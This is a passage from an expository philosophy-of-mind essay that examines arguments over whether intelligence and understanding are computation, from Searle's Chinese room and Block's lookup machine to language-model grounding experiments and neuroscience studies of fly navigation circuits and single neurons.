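The reply about the autopilot is close to the argument of Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl and colleagues in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already listed the possible situations and moves. Organisms live in a large world, where problems come without a list and almost nothing in the surroundings matters. Their reasoning is approximately this:

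1. To act in a large world, an organism has to pick out what is relevant to it.
2. An algorithm can work only on a problem that already has defined inputs, rules and goals.
3. So no algorithm can do the picking out, because it would need a definition of what is relevant before it began.
4. Organisms do it, so what they do is not, at bottom, computation.

In their view, organisms can do this because they continually build and maintain themselves, which gives them needs that make things in the world matter to them.

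The step from the second premise to the third is doubtful. An algorithm needs defined inputs, but nobody has to define which of them are relevant. A network that learns to recognize animals in photographs starts with millions of brightness values and no information about which matter. By the end of training, it responds to ears and fur but not to the sky. Jaeger and colleagues can say that people chose the photographs and set the goal of recognizing animals. They are right about goals, since the network itself has no need to recognize animals.

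But organisms don't start from nothing either. A bacterium inherits its receptors and its need for food, and it can't discover that a chemical matters if none of its receptors responds to it. Its descendants might discover this if a mutation gives them a receptor that does. Copying errors could likewise give the descendants of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine a new kind of sensor, even though every step of their construction follows a rule.

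Jaeger and colleagues also hold that nobody can write down a complete formal description of how organisms pick out what is relevant. They may well be right, but that would not by itself show that the process isn't computation. A large neural network does only arithmetic, yet nobody can write down in usable form what makes it classify one photograph as a cat and another as a fox.

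## Thought experiments about programs and understanding

Lucas and Penrose looked for a task that no program can do. The American philosophers John Searle and Ned Block imagined programs that converse as well as people do, and argued that such programs could still lack understanding or intelligence.

A thought experiment can refute a definition of intelligence, or a claim that one thing is by its nature enough for another, even if nobody builds the machine it describes. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, compares this to refuting a definition of life on which paper clips are alive. We can reject that definition without having a better one. We can learn from a thought experiment what follows from our concepts, but not what real machines do. The argument also depends on our judgment of the imagined case, and that judgment may be poor when the case is unlike anything we have met.

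### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a customer's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so. Some people in AI held that programs like this literally understood the stories.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out when certain others come in, and he recognizes the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call what they send in "stories" and "questions", and what he sends back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. The argument is roughly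 this:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could follow any program for conversing in Chinese and still understand no Chinese.
3. As far as the program goes, a computer that runs it has nothing that this person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he allows that some other chemistry might do what brains do. He also admits that he hasn't shown that people understand English without running a program. He says only that nobody has given any reason to think they run one. He therefore concludes that computation isn't sufficient for understanding, but it could still be necessary or part of the explanation.

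Earlier writers had also imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

The most common objection is the systems reply, according to which the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and his notes, does. On this view, he is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concludes that the system doesn't know either, because everything in it is also in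 him.

That last step is doubtful, because parts of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that something in a cricketer's brain solves the equations needed to catch a ball, though few cricketers could solve them on paper. The philosopher David Cole notes that if someone sent in the Chinese for "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer wouldn't describe Searle's breakfast. If anyone understands the question, it is someone whose memories and opinions differ from Searle's, and we can't infer anything about them from Searle's ignorance of Chinese.

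Searle thinks the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He is right that the reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But he was the one offering a proof, and he hasn't shown that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. He also objects, less convincingly, that if the system understands, so does his stomach, since it too has inputs and outputs and carries out some program. A stomach doesn't carry out a program for Chinese conversation, except under the kind of labelling that Searle used on his wall.

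Our judgment about the room may also be unreliable because a person would run the program so slowly. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion steps of arithmetic for each word or piece of a word. At one step a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to do the same. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible.

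Defenders of the robot reply concede more to Searle. They accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what words mean, but argue that one with a camera and arms could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still has only symbols. Jerry Fodor objects that this rules out only one kind of connection between symbols and the world, in which a man relays the symbols, and that other kinds might work.

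Searle also points out that anyone who makes this reply already accepts that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. This matters for pancomputationalism about intelligence because, if understanding the word "hamburger" requires some causal connection with hamburgers, two machines could run the same program while only one of them understood the word.

### What the room implies about intelligence

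In a 2010 summary, Searle said he had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness or intentionality (being about something). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness. If the room lacks only a conscious feeling of understanding, the argument shows nothing about intelligence in the sense of competence, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle himself separates competence from intentionality when he says that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality".

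If what the room lacks is meaning, the argument may have some bearing on intelligence. Someone who could discuss hamburgers in fluent Chinese but couldn't pick one out on a tray would lack an ability as well as a feeling. A lack of meaning would then limit intelligence wherever it affected what the system could do. Searle stipulates that it makes no difference in a conversation by text.

If a program's stored symbols mean nothing except to its programmers, computational explanations could also be weaker. We might explain a program's answer about the burnt hamburger by saying that it stores the information that people don't eat burnt food. But that explanation would really be about the programmers, and we would have to explain the answer by the program's rules alone.

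### Block's lookup machine

Block argues against a definition of intelligence, inspired by Turing's conversational test, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He imagines a team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party talks sensibly, perhaps by asking themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it meets the definition by always replying sensibly.

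His estimate of its size starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

A machine could store less by using a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the two sides take turns, only the judge's 50 sentences vary, so the tree needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Both machines would probably need to store even more, because a judge could also type nonsense or sentences of other lengths.

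Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But any real system that can keep up an hour's conversation on whatever the judge chooses must work out most of its replies, because there isn't room to store them.

One explanation of the machine's stupidity is that its programmers did all the thinking. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play is theirs. But Block's case doesn't depend on this explanation. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because all it does is match strings of letters. Two systems could therefore be equally capable of conversation while only one is intelligent, because they produce their replies differently.

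Block says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked on different principles from ours. He concludes only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour doesn't count as intelligent. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this is.

One reason to agree with Block is that his machine cannot deal with new situations. It never meets one, because its programmers have prepared for them all. If they had left out a remark, the machine could not reply to it, while a person can usually answer an unfamiliar remark from general knowledge. Daniel Dennett proposed adding a condition to the definition of intelligence, that the system must produce its replies without an explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that this condition already makes the internal process part of what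 intelligence is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, its answer to a question about today's news might reveal this. Block replies that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. He adds that a robot version could store a response to every possible series of sensory inputs, because senses have limited resolution.

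If Block is right, having the right inputs and outputs isn't enough for intelligence. Computationalists can still explain intelligence by computation, but since the lookup machine computes too, they have to say which computations make a system intelligent. Chalmers does this by requiring parts that affect one another in the right pattern.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between systems that match in their inputs and outputs, in the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs, or in their physical structure. Two programs that both sort lists correctly, for example, may use different algorithms. In these terms, Block argues that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough for intelligence, and Searle argues that even the same algorithm isn't enough for understanding.

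### Replacing neurons with chips

Searle also considered a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man reproducing the pattern of firings by opening and closing valves on water pipes, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

It is much less obvious if the change happens inside someone's head. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells with chips, a few at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. On a view like Searle's, you would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. As an argument about intelligence, the case runs like this:

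1. A chip could match everything that a neuron does to the rest of the brain.
2. Replacing one neuron with such a chip would therefore leave the person's abilities unchanged.
3. Surgeons could repeat this until no neurons remained.
4. So a brain made of chips could have all the abilities of the original.

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) disputes the first premise. The argument is persuasive if a neuron only adds up electrical signals and either fires or doesn't, but neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a single synapse. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Neurons and astrocytes use the molecule ATP both to store energy and to send signals, so it is hard to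 separate the brain's energy supply from its signalling.

A neuron also changes as it works, which alters how it responds later. A chip with the same inputs and outputs over time would have to detect and release the same chemicals and adapt in the same way, all at the right speed. A computer inside the chip could try to simulate the chemistry, but simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. Cao concludes that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that anything that does everything a neuron does may have to be very similar to a neuron.

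This is a strong objection to the claim that we could swap every neuron for a chip and change nothing. It is weaker against the claim that a machine could be as intelligent as a person, because intelligence doesn't require an exact copy of a brain. Neurons die, and coffee changes the brain's chemistry, yet people can still do arithmetic. Cao doubts only that the whole range of mental states could be duplicated, and is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities. The replacement argument therefore doesn't establish that a brain of chips is possible, but her objection leaves open whether a machine built on other principles could be intelligent.

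### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In his best-known comparison, Searle says that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He adds that simulating the chemistry of lactation would not produce milk.

A simulated calculation, however, is a calculation. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 has added the numbers. Searle disputes this because a computer that prints "4" does not understand that the symbol means four. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, on the view he calls weak AI, a computer's apparent calculation is only "as-if". But the lamp with the pull cord really does keep track of parity without understanding what it is doing.

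The main reason to group intelligence with calculation is that many of its products, such as forecasts and chess moves, are information, and information is just as good whatever produced it. Cao objects that this confuses the output with the process. We don't care whether a chess program prints or speaks its move, because we can translate either into a move on the board, but that doesn't mean the process behind the move could run in any material.

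Block gives a different reason for doubt by describing a robot that looks like you and contains a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, a computer inside it works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it. Block thinks that the robot simulates your thinking without having your thoughts, though he warns in a note that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate.

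He may be right about the thoughts, but the robot would have your competence. Suppose someone gives it a mathematical problem that you have never seen but could solve. To predict your answer, the computer has to reach the solution, normally by going through the steps you would take. Unlike the lookup machine, it can do this for problems nobody prepared it for.

Acting in the world is harder to classify. A simulation of the ship's autopilot in a simulated sea steers nothing, but the same program steers a real ship if we connect it to a real compass and rudder motor. We could also connect a simulated storm to a sprinkler, and people would get wet. The cases differ because a storm supplies water, which the sprinkler would do here, whereas an autopilot only has to determine the angle of the rudder, which the program does itself.

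Simulating the problem-solving part of intelligence produces real problem-solving, just as simulating a calculation produces a real calculation, provided that the system's inputs and outputs are connected to whatever it is dealing with. Simulating the work of keeping a body alive doesn't keep anything alive, just as simulating a storm or milk doesn't produce either one. A simulated bacterium, for example, digests no food. Those who define cognition as self-maintenance, as Dodig-Crnkovic does, therefore have a principled reason to say that a simulation of it isn't the real thing. If intelligence is defined as competence, a simulation often lacks only a connection to the world.

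### Whether a language model's states are about anything

Searle's claim that computers have symbols without meanings became known in AI as the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated. If a system only connects symbols with other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them could be about the world. Language models work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers shaped by training. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) restates the problem for these models by distinguishing two kinds of grounding. Relational grounding concerns how words or internal states relate to one another, as "dog" does to "animal". Referential grounding concerns whether they are connected to things in the world, such as actual dogs.

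Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that the way language models achieve their fluency "fatally undermines Searle's argument". That seems too strong, because the man in Searle's room could do the vector arithmetic by hand and still learn no Chinese. But researchers can now look inside a system that converses and change its internal states to see what effect they have.

The clearest experiment used a much simpler model, Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training included neither the rules nor a view of the board, but it developed internal states that matched the contents of each square. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers then edited those states. One team changed a disc from black to white, and another erased a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal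 on the edited board but not on the original one.

The experiment shows that the model uses these states to choose its moves. That matters because a match between an internal state and a fact doesn't mean that the system represents the fact, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. A tree's rings, for example, match past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use them. The same overview reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found states in Meta's language model Llama-2 that track places and times.

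Othello is an easy case, with only 64 squares and no hidden information. The result also doesn't settle what the model's states refer to. The model would have developed the same states if the lists had recorded a game with the same structure, played with coins on a tiled floor. Its states capture how the squares and discs are related, but nothing in them determines that they refer to wooden discs rather than coins.

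*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related argument that language models learn patterns in what people say about the world, not patterns in the world itself. A person can compare the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" with how things are, but a model trained on text can compare it only with more text. Some philosophers answer that a word's meaning is its role among other words and thoughts, a role that a model can learn. The paper replies that in people these roles depend on perception, movement and shared practices.

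*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, and that models can't plausibly have the right ones. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that merely intending to belong to a community that uses the words may be enough. Someone who has only read the name of a distant town can refer to it, because other people's use of the name leads back to the town. The 2025 paper answers that belonging to a community may settle which language someone is speaking, but often doesn't settle which of two things an ambiguous word refers to. It also accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. If so, a model's answers can be competent whether or not the model means anything by them.

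Another possibility is that models get their connection to the world from the people who wrote their training text. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that symbol grounding can emerge in models trained only to predict the next word. But it leaves open whether these models ground the symbols themselves or use the grounding already present in human-written text. A secondhand connection doesn't rule out reference, since someone who has never been to Paris also gets most of what she means by the name from other people. She could go and see Paris, though, and a model with only text could not. A model with a camera and a robot's body could. Searle's reply is that the camera would only give the model more symbols, but this applies equally to the signals from a person's eyes.

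## Experiments on what brains compute

Searle said that nobody had given any reason to think people understand English by running a program. Neuroscientists have looked for computation in the brain since 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts described a simplified neuron that does logic. Their neuron adds the signals arriving at one moment and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs of strength 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes AND, because it fires only when both inputs are active. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. An inhibitory input, which prevents firing, lets the neuron compute NOT.

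One such neuron can't compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input would have to reach the threshold by itself, so both together would exceed it, and the neuron would fire when it should stay silent. The even/odd automaton needs XOR at every step, since its next state is Odd if the current state is Odd or the new digit is 1, but not both. A small network can compute XOR by using an AND neuron to block the output of an OR neuron. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* reports that researchers long believed XOR always required something more complex than a single cell.

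Real neurons turned out to be much more complicated than this, and researchers needed a way to say which facts about them matter. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the material that carries out the procedure. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, illustrates this with multiplication. A microchip might multiply 12 by 34 by adding 12 × 30 and 12 × 4, or by adding up twelve 34s. Piccinini adds a level that Marr left out, the architecture. This is the arrangement of working parts, such as a processor and a memory, that allows the material to follow the procedure.

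Researchers can't tell from an answer alone which procedure produced it. To show that a brain performs a particular computation, they have to find the procedure in its cells.

### The fruit fly's compass

They have come closest in the fruit fly. A fly walking in the dark can keep track of which way it is facing by adding up its turns:

current heading = starting heading + sum of all turns since then

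Vivek Jayaraman and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia found neurons that do this. They held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a floating ball, and watched its brain through a microscope using a protein that glows when neurons are active. In a doughnut-shaped part of the brain, a single patch of activity, which they call a bump, moves around the ring as the fly turns.

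Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out how the turns move the bump. The compass neurons in the ring pass their activity to two groups of "shift" neurons, one more active when the fly turns clockwise and the other when it turns anticlockwise. The shift neurons send signals back to the ring, slightly to one side of where the activity came from. During a turn, the more active group excites the compass neurons next to the bump, so the bump moves.

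In ten flies walking in darkness, the difference in activity between the two groups had an average correlation of 0.65 with the fly's turning speed, where 1 would be a perfect match. Twelve shift neurons, recorded individually, fired an average of 5.6 more times per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. Blocking the shift neurons' output showed that the activity of the compass neurons depends on it.

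These recordings fit the proposed procedure, but a stronger test is to change the bump and see what the circuit does next. Kim, Rouault and colleagues did this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), using flies whose compass neurons they had genetically altered to respond to light. They created an artificial bump by shining a laser on one part of the ring. As it grew, the original bump faded away, because the circuit can't represent north and southwest at the same time (Simons Foundation, *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017). After the laser went off, the artificial bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. If the neurons had simply competed to be active, the bump should sometimes have jumped to a distant position.

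Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed the model's moves, but the artificial bump had no significant effect on the tethered flies' behavior. So the fly experiment shows that the circuit maintains a heading, but not that the fly uses it.

Later work makes it likely that the fly uses its compass. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* describes a circuit that compares the fly's heading with a goal direction represented by other neurons and produces a signal to turn left or right. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, published in 2026, examined flies that follow the edge of an odour plume and find their way back to it from memory. Their compass stayed aligned with their heading relative to the wind, whether or not they could smell the odour.

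Neighbouring circuits seem to do trigonometry. A fly in a crosswind doesn't travel in the direction it is facing, so its brain has to combine several directions and speeds, which means adding vectors. The activity in some rows of neurons has the shape of a wave, whose height represents a vector's length and whose position represents its angle. Adding two such waves neuron by neuron gives another wave of the same kind:

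a cos(x − α) + b cos(x − β) = c cos(x − γ)

Here c and γ are exactly the length and angle of the sum of the two vectors. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* explains how the region's wiring could perform this addition. Shifting a wave by half a turn reverses its vector, and *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes neurons that can do this. The procedure is quite specific, and nobody would attribute it to the fly's digestive organs.

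### What a single human neuron can do

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that a single human neuron might be able to compute XOR. They recorded from dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, in living tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, count these among the first such recordings from human cortical dendrites. In some dendrites, a moderate input set off a strong electrical spike, but a larger input produced a weaker one.

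A McCulloch–Pitts neuron never responds less when it receives more excitation. A dendrite that responds less to stronger input can compute XOR if either of two inputs is enough to make it spike but both together are too much. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this in a computer model based on their measurements. They recorded the unusual response in real tissue, but they didn't observe a person's brain using it to solve an XOR problem. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues describe how the main upper dendrite in Gidon and colleagues' model computes something like XOR, the cell body something like OR, and other branches AND.

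Whether a single neuron could compute XOR in a living brain depends on when its input signals arrive. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) simulated three human neurons with different shapes. When the signals arrived at random moments, either input alone made the cell fire and both together silenced it, whether the connections were close together or spread out. When all the signals in a pathway arrived at the same instant, this XOR-like response broke down. No one yet knows how often the conditions for XOR occur in the brain, or whether other cells use the result.

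In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London investigated how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron from the cortex. They trained networks on a detailed simulation of such a neuron and needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021). *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the total at about 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In a comparison that Shapira and colleagues review, networks of every depth imitated a model human neuron less accurately than a model rat neuron.

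The size of the network measures how hard the neuron is to imitate with one particular kind of component. It doesn't show that each neuron is a small computer with hundreds of parts, as people sometimes take these figures to mean. A flag flapping in the wind might need an even larger network, even though the flag isn't solving a problem. ELSC refers to the complexity potentially available to a neuron and leaves open how much of it the brain uses.

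### Models of a fly's brain and a mouse's cortex

Researchers have also built models of whole circuits and brains. The most complete one uses a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, which lists more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in it the same simple rule:

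dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

The neuron's voltage, v, rises with the input g from other neurons and otherwise returns to its resting value v₀ (−52 millivolts) at a speed set by T. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Firing raises the voltage of the neurons it excites and lowers the voltage of those it inhibits, and the effect is larger when there are more connections between the two neurons. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of a single connection, and took the other values from earlier measurements.

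When researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of a fly's brain, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The researchers also compared the model with living flies, activating 106 types of neuron one at a time with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right for 87%. Over all 164 predictions tested, the model was right in 91% of cases, or 84% without this experiment. The lower figure is probably the fairer measure.

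Some of the successes were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, and the researchers confirmed this by activating them in real flies.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey et al., 2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that uses no wiring diagram. The researchers trained a deep neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice as the mice watched videos. The network also received each mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. The researchers then kept the core of the network fixed and fitted only the outer parts to new mice.

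Accuracy was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to exceed 0.65, while a network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. The model had trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing spots and drifting stripes. It could also classify neurons by anatomical type, although the core had not been trained to do this.

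### Why prediction is not enough

The mouse model's accuracy doesn't show that the mouse's neurons compute, just as an accurate forecast doesn't show that a storm does. It also doesn't show that the neurons, if they do compute, do so in the same way as the model. The model's core consists of standard machine learning components that don't correspond to particular cells, and a very different network might predict the same responses equally well. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes much simpler networks, some with only two layers, that predict the responses of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. If a deep network and a shallow one both predict well, we can't tell from their accuracy which procedure the cortex follows, if either.

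The fly model is better evidence that brains compute, because each of its parts stands for one real neuron and the researchers checked what happens when they activate or silence that neuron. It still isn't quite enough, because a model of a river system with one channel for each real channel could predict what happens when someone dams a tributary, even though the river isn't computing.

A river delivers water, and we can't describe that result apart from the water. A signal that represented water would be no use to the fields downstream. The taste circuit determines whether the proboscis extends. Light works as well as sugar, provided that it activates the right neurons, because the next neuron in the circuit responds to that activity whatever started it. The model ignores the shapes of the neurons and most of their chemistry but still gets most of its predictions right, which suggests that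 much of the circuit's behaviour depends on its pattern of connections. Chalmers's argument requires this of minds in general, which do far more than decide whether an insect eats.

The compass provides evidence that the feeding model doesn't, because researchers can say what its activity represents and which rule updates it. The rule is to add up turns, and they can state it without mentioning neurons. The compass meets the definition of computation that most of the debate relies on, although the neuroscientist Romain Brette and the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta have broader doubts about explaining brains this way.

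### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Researchers had an idea of the compass's procedure before they tested it, because theorists had proposed ring-shaped networks of this kind decades earlier. Much of neuroscience instead starts by collecting recordings and then looks for patterns in them. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether that approach would find a computation in a device known to perform one.

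Jonas and Kording chose the processor of an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors. Other people had already photographed the chip, traced every connection and built an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviours, and a transistor switching on as a neuron firing. They had complete, noise-free data, which no neuroscientist has had for a brain.

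One standard method is to damage part of a brain and see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording tried this on a microprocessor by disabling its transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 prevented all the games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and the games use these circuits differently. A careless researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that a transistor is specialized for *Donkey Kong* because disabling it stops only that game.

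Another method looks for neurons that respond to a particular feature of the world. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the point most recently displayed on the screen, although none of them is directly related to brightness. Averaged activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were only by-products of the chip's operation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip physically has only one.

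The methods had some success. An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading and writing. A test for influence between regions found some real connections but missed others. But none of the results showed what an engineering student learns, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

Jonas and Kording admit that a brain isn't a processor. Their experiment also put the methods at a disadvantage in one way, because the simulation was too slow to play the games and they studied only how the chip started them up. They say they might have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Defenders of the standard methods can fairly object that a good experiment on a brain tries to isolate one ability.

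The microprocessor study weakens arguments both for and against the view that brains compute. A neuron's response to faces is weak evidence that it computes anything about faces, because transistors in the chip responded to brightness without computing it. Failing to find a program in neural recordings is also weak evidence that there isn't one, because the same methods didn't find the program in a computer. Even an exact simulation of the chip didn't make its procedure obvious, so a perfect copy of the fly's wiring might not reveal what most of the fly's brain computes.

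Jonas and Kording also remark that if researchers could guess the right structure, testing it would be fairly easy. That is roughly what happened with the compass. This approach looks promising for small circuits with a single clear task, but it may not help much with planning or conversation, because nobody has nearly as precise a guess about how those work.

### Neither digital nor analog

If brains do compute, we can ask whether they do it as digital computers do. McCulloch and Pitts thought so, because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Piccinini disagrees, and explained why in a 2013 paper with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar.

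Piccinini's argument that neurons compute resembles the point about the taste circuit. The eye, the ear and the skin respond to different things, but they all send the brain signals in the form of spikes. How the brain processes these spikes depends on their rate and timing, not on whether light or sound caused them. We could therefore state the rules that neural processes follow without mentioning the material, and Piccinini counts following such rules as computation.

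A digital computer works on strings of digits. Each digit belongs to one of a few types and has a definite place in the string, so 1011 differs from 1101. To read a series of spikes as digits, we would have to know how long each digit lasts and which spikes in one neuron belong with which spikes in another. Piccinini argues that nothing in the brain determines this. The next neuron responds to the rate and timing of the spikes, which vary by degrees. Firing 21 times in a second instead of 20 usually has only a slight effect, whereas changing one binary digit can turn 1 into 1,025.

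Spikes also differ from the continuous quantities in an analog computer such as Bush's Differential Analyser, because they are separate events. Piccinini concludes that neural computation is a third kind, neither digital nor analog.

The fly's compass is a small ring of neurons, and theorists had expected a ring that small to hold only a few fixed headings. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, compared the position of the bump of neural activity that marks the heading before and after pauses in walking, and found no sign that it slipped towards fixed positions. They then proved that even a very small ring can hold any heading if the neurons excite their neighbours at exactly the right strength. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths, so a ring of six has three. Small errors in the strength, or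 noise, easily disturb the ring. The compass therefore represents a smoothly varying angle, which isn't how a digital computer stores a number, but its neurons still communicate partly by spikes.

Jonas and Kording mention that brain rhythms may work as clock signals, but a clock alone wouldn't turn spikes into digits. The neurons would also have to respond the same way despite small differences in the timing and number of spikes within each beat, as a transistor does at 2.0 and 2.1 volts. In the compass, however, these small differences move the bump by the right amount.

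Piccinini rejects the popular argument that brains aren't digital computers because brains do many things at once. Digital computers do too, at the level of their circuits. His own argument is more damaging to Fodor's language of thought theory, according to which thinking is processing sentence-like strings of symbols, much as an ordinary computer does. Piccinini accepts that some of our thoughts have a language-like structure, but he doesn't think the brain has the architecture Fodor's theory needs.

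His conclusion is compatible with the brain computing in the broad sense, but it means that someone who calls the brain a computer can't simply assume that it has a program, a memory with addresses, or separate hardware and software.

### What would count against the claim

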